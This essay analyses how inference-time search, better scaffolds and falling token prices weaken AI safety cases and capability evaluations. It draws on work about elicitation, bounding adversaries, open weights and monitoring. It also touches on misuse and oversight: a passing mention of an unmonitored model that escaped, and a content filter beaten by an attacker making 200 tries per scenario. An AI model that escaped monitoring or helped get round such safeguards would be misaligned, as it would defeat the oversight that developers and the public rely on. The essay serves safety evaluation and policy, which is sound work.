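One objection to Brown's recommendation is that evaluators lack the money, time and access to follow it. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers said good security benchmarks were becoming prohibitively expensive as they used more computation. Some had only days with a model before its release, down from weeks. Outside researchers often share a single access point with a usage cap.

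Money alone would not remove these limits. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on AISI's hardest range took 42.6 hours. A tester with five days of access, running one attempt at a time, could finish only two runs of that length. Running attempts in parallel would solve the problem, but a shared, rate-limited connection prevents this. A rule on access might therefore help outside evaluators more than a rule on budgets.

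Cost is a weaker excuse for developers, who control the hardware and can start testing earlier. OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation of the runs it covers, according to Constantin. The company requires it for reinforcement learning on its stronger models, so it evidently will pay for safety measures it considers necessary. Evaluators also don't need to spend $10 million on every model and task. They could run a cheap test first and spend heavily only where the curve is still rising and the result would matter.

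A better reason for keeping a small fixed budget is that it makes results comparable, which is why AISI still tracks time horizons at 2.5 million tokens. Compute curves also allow comparison, since readers can compare two curves at any budget both cover. Choosing whether to set the budget in tokens or money is harder. In AISI's network tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cost about 70 times as much per token as DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the same amount of money buys about 70 times as many tokens from the DeepSeek model. An attacker with a fixed sum to spend would get those extra tokens, so a ranking based on equal tokens may understate the danger from cheap models.

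The strongest reply is that a larger budget often wouldn't change what the developer does. Once Astra had met the Critical threshold, a higher score could not have moved it to a stricter category. Anthropic intends to maintain its existing protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons, so more proof that a model can give such help would add little. OpenAI's monitoring rule applies to every model at or above the level of Sol, so the company no longer has to establish exactly what each one can do before deciding to monitor it.

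But this reply only covers models that already have the safeguards. A developer that underestimates a model may also leave them off, as OpenAI did when it didn't monitor the model that escaped. Extra search is most useful when a model is just below a threshold and a different result would lead to stronger protections. It is also useful before a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can't add monitoring to the copies later. A sensible rule would base the amount of search on the decision being made instead of requiring the same large test every time.

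### What training-compute thresholds still capture

The laws also determine which models deserve scrutiny, based on training compute. The EU presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, and California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10^26. Training compute is easy to calculate before anyone tests the model, but it doesn't account for how much computation users will later use to run it.

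Toby Ord's 2025 essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, argues that compute thresholds may become less useful for triggering scrutiny as more of a model's performance comes from inference. It adds that greater use of inference would raise developers' marginal costs and reduce the need for very large data centres. If developers instead use inference during training, for example to produce better training material, governments may know less about the most capable models.

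MIRI estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) to perform as well. At the same rate, a tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to about a fivefold increase in training compute, which is within the range of three to ten that Forethought cited.

A 25-fold increase in running costs is small for a single attack. If a model at California's threshold could do something in a $10 run, a model trained with a tenth of the compute might do it for about $250 at the same price per token, and one trained with a hundredth might do it for about $6,300. Someone with one valuable target could pay either amount, but a company serving millions of customers could not easily multiply its running costs by 25, let alone 630. Training-compute thresholds therefore still work reasonably well for identifying models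 that make a capability cheap and widely available. They work much less well for identifying every model that a determined attacker could use to achieve the same result once.

The exchange rate is an average, and it probably overstates how well small models do on the most worrying tasks. MIRI finds that larger models gain more from each token on hard, long tasks, while smaller ones gain more on easy tasks. Models with more training also score higher at any given inference budget, so the highest scores still require both training and inference compute. A lightly trained model may never complete a 20-hour network attack, however many tokens it gets, which is a good reason to keep the thresholds as a first filter.

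Token prices are falling. MIRI notes that developers consistently train smaller models on more data than would make the best use of their training compute, which makes sense if they want cheap inference. As prices fall, an attacker can more cheaply compensate for a tenfold cut in training, while the thresholds set by legislators stay the same.

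## What a safety case should assume about later search

Legislators set thresholds for whole classes of models, but a safety case concerns a single model, so its developer can state how much later search the case allows for and revise the figure when prices or scaffolds change. Any developer who relies on an inability argument makes an assumption about later search, even if it is unwritten. The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues sets out every step of the argument, which makes it a good place to look for that assumption.

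### The argument premise by premise

The template's conclusion is that a model would create no unacceptable cyber risk even without safeguards. For familiar kinds of attack, the argument is roughly this:

1. The developer has identified the easiest ways in which the model could enable serious harm. Each combines an actor, a method and a target.
2. The proxy tasks are a good indicator of whether the model could help with the real activity.
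3. A certain score on those tasks marks the point at which the model would raise the actor to a higher level of skill, for instance from amateur to apprentice security specialist.
4. The tests cover the main ways the actor might use the model, from asking it questions to running it as an agent.
5. The model scored below the threshold, and nobody made a serious error in running the tests or interpreting the results.
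6. The evaluators got as much out of the model as the actor could.

Search most directly threatens the claim about elicitation at the end, but it also affects earlier steps, such as the use of proxy tasks. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that proxy tasks support a safety argument only if a model that fails them could not succeed at the dangerous task. A security puzzle has one solution on one machine, while a real attacker may be able to choose among a thousand poorly defended companies and need only one success. If the model can break into 1% of them, its score looks low, but an attacker who tries them all can expect ten break-ins.

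The threshold also depends on a search budget. Ideally, evaluators set the threshold by measuring how well amateurs and apprentices perform with only internet search. These people have limited time and the model has limited tokens, so the comparison depends on both limits. A model that scores below the apprentices with 2 million tokens may score above them with 50 million.

Under the template, amateurs call for less elicitation than sophisticated actors. That is reasonable for scaffolds and fine-tuning, which take skill to do well, but larger token budgets mostly take money. In its tests on simulated attacks, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical sophistication from the operator. An amateur can also download a scaffold that an expert has published. Evaluators therefore need to estimate an actor's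 skill and money separately.

The template also suggests that if a model can't enable the easiest attacks, serious concerns elsewhere are unlikely. A developer who combined this shortcut with limited elicitation could miss a dangerous actor. If the model failed to help an amateur in a short, cheap test, the developer might infer that it wouldn't help a state either, even though a state would search for far longer.

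None of the premises includes a date, but the template does call for developers to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case when circumstances change and keep an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. It introduces these measures for novel kinds of attack, but they are needed just as much when a new scaffold makes a familiar attack easier. For familiar attacks, the template suggests that evaluators watch public leaderboards for better scaffolds and tools, though it acknowledges that some actors have reasons to keep their improvements secret.

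### Stating the assumptions openly

Barnett and Thiergart of MIRI want regulators to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations and submit those assumptions to outside experts for review. For existing models, the main assumptions they list are that evaluators have considered every relevant threat, that the proxy tasks are valid and that elicitation was adequate.

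Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might justify the assumption about elicitation when the concern is human misuse, if evaluators have advantages over attackers. Evaluators might take a version of the model that has had no safety training and fine-tune it for the dangerous task, while the public gets only monitored access. When the concern is a model that causes harm on its own initiative, evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to show that they have.

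A safety case might state that for six months after release, no amateur will spend more than $100 on a target, tokens will not become more than five times cheaper, and no available scaffold will need less than a third of the tokens that the evaluators' scaffold needed. An expert can dispute each number, and people outside the company can notice when an assumption stops being true. This would be more useful than a bare statement that elicitation was adequate, which gives a reviewer little to check.

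Barnett and Thiergart also want AI development to halt if a developer can't justify its assumptions. They say many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well, so a government that applied this rule strictly might stop a great deal of frontier development. Someone who rejects that consequence can still accept the case for disclosure. The paper exempts from disclosure details that would alert attackers to new threats.

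### Evaluators who stand in for every user

Developers can't test what every future user will do, so they have to use their own staff or contractors as substitutes. Redwood Research calls a substitute a bounding adversary if it is at least as dangerous as the people it represents. Its example is a red team (people who attack a system to test it) of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all such terrorists combined, and each is probably more skilled. If this team can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either.

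Redwood's example compares labour and skill, but a bounding adversary also needs enough money for search. It has to match the combined attempts of all users, because one success by anyone may be enough. If 10,000 people each spend $10 on the same task, the adversary needs $100,000 to match them.

The comparison is simplest in what Redwood calls a stationary deployment, where the model and its environment stay fixed. Real deployments change, but a developer who hosts the model can treat them as a series of short fixed periods and repeat the evaluation in each. When outsiders publish a better scaffold, the red team can use it in the next round, so it doesn't fall behind the lone terrorists, who read the same publications. If the red team then finds that the model is dangerous, the developer can restrict access or withdraw it. The bound on what attackers can do therefore only has to hold until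 the next evaluation.

Open weights have no such end date, and Redwood thinks a developer probably cannot find a bounding adversary for the whole machine-learning research community. Repeating the evaluation would still reveal that the model had become more dangerous, but the developer could no longer withdraw the copies.

Theft of the weights has much the same effect. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a second paper by Barnett and Thiergart, observes that attackers who obtain the weights are in essentially the same position as the evaluators. The inability argument therefore also assumes that the weights are secure. States are a difficult case even when they are, because state resources are classified, so a developer cannot know how large a red team it would need to match them.

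### What an actor could get from the model, and by when

Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and GovAI propose in *Position* (2026) that evaluators change the question they ask. They use "non-model gains" to mean improvements that don't come from a better base model. Inference gain comes from using more computation to run the model, systems gain from scaffolds, tools or fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, and asset gain from restricted resources, such as a government's private list of software flaws.

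The paper gives examples of the first two. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using more tokens. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack scaffold around Claude Code. Building such a scaffold takes expertise, but the design can spread freely once it is known.

According to the paper, a model's absolute limit is increasingly hard to determine because developers can't anticipate all such gains. It describes developers shifting towards asking what capabilities "an actor with given resources" can elicit over a given time. This question suits a safety case better than "what can the model do?", because evaluators can turn the resources into a number of tokens and attempts, and the time into a date for the next test. It also makes the developer responsible for estimating those resources. The paper cautions that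 developers may still not anticipate everything people will get from a model.

One objection in the paper is that the base model still limits what any scaffold or token budget can achieve. Many of the best-known successes did use models at or near the frontier. The reply is that even if the upper limit is fixed, more people can carry out harmful tasks as cheaper and more widely available models become capable of them.

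That reply is convincing about society, but it doesn't show that search can push a particular model past its limit. Some models appear to have limits that matter, at least in the scaffolds tested, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on AISI's hardest network range. If a developer could show that a model's limit is well below the danger threshold, later search would not matter much. But evaluators can only find the limit by searching, so the objection doesn't justify running a small test.

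### A threshold at 20%

AISI's hypothetical model, which solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, shows how much the verdict can depend on the budget. Suppose a safety case says the model is safe as long as it solves fewer than 20% of the proxy tasks. If success rises by an equal amount with each doubling of the budget, then

success rate = 5% + 5.4 points × log₂(tokens / 2 million)

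The rate reaches 20% after about 2.8 doublings, at roughly 14 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million would report a score one quarter of the threshold.

At the average price AISI paid, $10 for 50 million tokens, 14 million tokens cost about $2.80. Anyone seriously interested in a target could pay that, so the inability argument fails immediately for most attackers. It might still hold for a casual user who would spend only $1 on an attempt, and the table shows how long it would hold for that user under different conditions.

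| Actor and conditions | Tokens, or their equivalent, per attempt | Forecast success | Below 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, current price and scaffold | 5 million | 12% | Yes |
| $1, scaffold that needs a third of the tokens | 15 million | 21% | No |
| $1, price cut of 80% | 25 million | 25% | No |
| $10, current price and scaffold | 50 million | 30% | No |
| $100, current price and scaffold | 500 million | 48% | No |

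The last row is the least reliable because it extends the line to ten times the largest budget in the example. The crossing point is also uncertain. Two measurements always fit a line perfectly, so they can't show whether the curve is a line. If each success rate came from 100 independent runs, and the true rates could be anywhere in their 95% confidence intervals, the crossing could be anywhere from about 5 million to 40 million tokens.

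The formula also assumes that the actor attempts each task only once. Five independent attempts of 2 million tokens each would cost a total of $2 per task. They would already solve about 23% of the tasks if the model had a 5% chance per attempt on every task, and fewer if the chance averaged 5% but varied between tasks.

A better scaffold can also raise success without a larger budget. With the budget held at 2 million tokens, a scaffold that removed 16% of the model's failures would raise success from 5% to 20%. Symbolica's scaffold removed about twice that share on grid puzzles. In a cybersecurity example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one type in a benchmark. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Few scaffolds are likely to help that much, but a developer who sees a score of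 5% can't rule out such a gain without trying some.

### How quickly search gets cheaper

For a frozen model, the relevant price is the cost of running the same weights. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 listed prices for AI models and found that the price of the same model fell by about 10% a year. At that rate, the number of tokens $1 buys in the worked example would take ten years to rise from 5 million to 14 million.

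Such an average can hide sudden changes. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July 2026, about five weeks after announcing the model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). Its users could then buy five times as many tokens for the same money. A cut of that size would take the $1 user in the example from 12% to 25% in a day.

For a model with downloadable weights, the cost depends more on hardware than on any company's pricing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If running costs fall correspondingly, the same $1 would be enough to reach the threshold in about two and a half years. Better software for running the model could shorten that time.

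The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls much faster when any model can be used. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell by a factor of 13 a year. The cost fell by a factor of 75 a year just after a model first reached a score, and by a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI had earlier estimated the fall at very roughly a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and cautioned that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate larger ones.

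Even after adjusting for quality, Zhu estimates a much slower decline of about 52% a year, or roughly a factor of two. Zhu also finds that the cost per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models use so many more tokens. Roodman and Bye measure something different, the cheapest way to reach a score, which is probably closer to what an attacker who shops around would pay. Zhu's result also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those suspected of contamination changes the annual rate by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the estimate.

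A safety case should not apply the factor of 13 to a frozen model, because much of the fall in cost comes from replacing one model with another. But if an attacker can get the same help from a newer model at a thirteenth of the cost, the older model's safety case may still be correct and yet no longer be much of a guide to the attacker's options.

A developer should plan for the lowest token price during the period that the safety case covers, because an attacker can buy tokens while they are cheap, even if prices later rise. Prices could rise again. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices plunged in 2026 while the cost of renting AI chips rose. He attributes the drop to open models and to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic that the two companies may not be able to sustain.

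### Testing beyond the actor's budget

The most direct remedy is to give evaluators more tokens and attempts than the actor could afford. Besides the test results, the developer then needs evidence about the actor's budget, the price of tokens and the available scaffolds. In the worked example, five runs of 50 million tokens on each of 100 tasks would cost only about $5,000, and the results would show clearly that the model does not stay below 20%.

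Testing becomes much more expensive when even one rare successful attack would be a disaster. Strong assurance then requires hundreds of test runs, all failures, for every attempt an attacker could make, so evaluators can't simply outspend a rich attacker. The results also cover only the scaffolds that existed at the time of the test.

A safety margin can allow for later improvements. The template recommends conservative thresholds for this reason. It mentions actors who keep better scaffolds secret and governments that might fine-tune a model on private data about software flaws. To choose the size of the margin, a developer needs a record of how much users have improved performance with the same weights on similar tasks. That record is still limited, and most of the good comparisons come from puzzles.

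Suppose the developer in the example wants to allow for an 80% price cut and a scaffold that needs a third of the tokens. Together they make each dollar go 15 times as far, which is equivalent to 3.9 doublings of the budget and adds 21 points to the score. That is more than the 20% threshold, so no score at the user's current budget would be low enough. If the model gained only 1 point per doubling, a margin of 4 points would be enough. Setting the margin as a multiple of the budget therefore makes more sense than setting it as a number of points. For the $1 user, evaluators would test with $15 per attempt and check whether the model stays below 20%. This works for price cuts and more efficient scaffolds, but a scaffold that gives the model a new ability could raise its score more than any multiple of the budget would.

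### Limiting search and testing again

A developer who hosts the model can also limit how much search anyone does. The safety case would then have to show that the limits apply to each person and not just to each account, that users can't save their progress and continue elsewhere, and that nobody can steal the weights. The developer would also have to change the claim to say only that users can't search for long enough to get the model to do the dangerous task, even though the model may be able to do it.

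A limit strict enough to be effective would interfere with ordinary work. The model in the example becomes dangerous at 14 million tokens, while Epoch AI allows 10 billion for one attempt at rebuilding a program. In the 2026 paper, Goemans and colleagues consider monitoring for unusual surges in computation instead. They doubt that misuse would always stand out from legitimate use, and think monitoring is most promising when combined with other signs, such as flags from a filter for dangerous content. They also note that identity checks on cloud customers may conflict with privacy rules.

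Re-testing keeps the assumptions up to date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that in safety-critical industries, a safety case stays in use from the start of development until the system is retired. A developer could set triggers for re-testing in advance, such as a new scaffold that does much better on a related benchmark, or a fall in prices. In the example, the $1 user crosses the threshold when a dollar goes 2.8 times as far. If the trigger were set at twice as far, the developer would re-test when the forecast is about 17.5%.

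The developer sets its own prices, so it can run the test before announcing a price cut, but it does not control other people's scaffolds. A safety case that relies on re-testing needs evidence that the developer would notice an important improvement and act on it in time. According to the template, this can fail because attackers may do harm before the developer notices, or because a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a successful model. Improvements that attackers keep secret would not set off a public trigger.

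### Relying on safeguards instead

When a model is close to a threshold, a developer may do better to assume that it has the dangerous ability and argue that safeguards prevent misuse. A better scaffold or a price cut doesn't directly refute that argument, because it already assumes the ability. The evidence has to come from attackers who adapt and make many attempts, and it has to cover monitoring, bans and how easily banned users can return under another name.

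Attackers can use search against the safeguards too. The filter Anthropic tested on Claude Fable 5.1 stopped most individual attempts but did little against an attacker with 200 tries per scenario. Someone who gets past the safeguards may then be able to use the model with a large token budget. So to judge how much harm one failure could cause, the developer still needs to know roughly what the model can do with that budget.

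These remedies can support one another when the model stays on the developer's servers. A large test can show how serious a failure would be, while limits and monitoring give the developer time to respond to a new scaffold. Releasing the weights removes most of this protection, because users can ignore limits, remove safeguards and keep their copies after a bad re-test result. The developer then has to rely on a larger test and a wider margin before release, and on defences outside the model, such as DNA suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.
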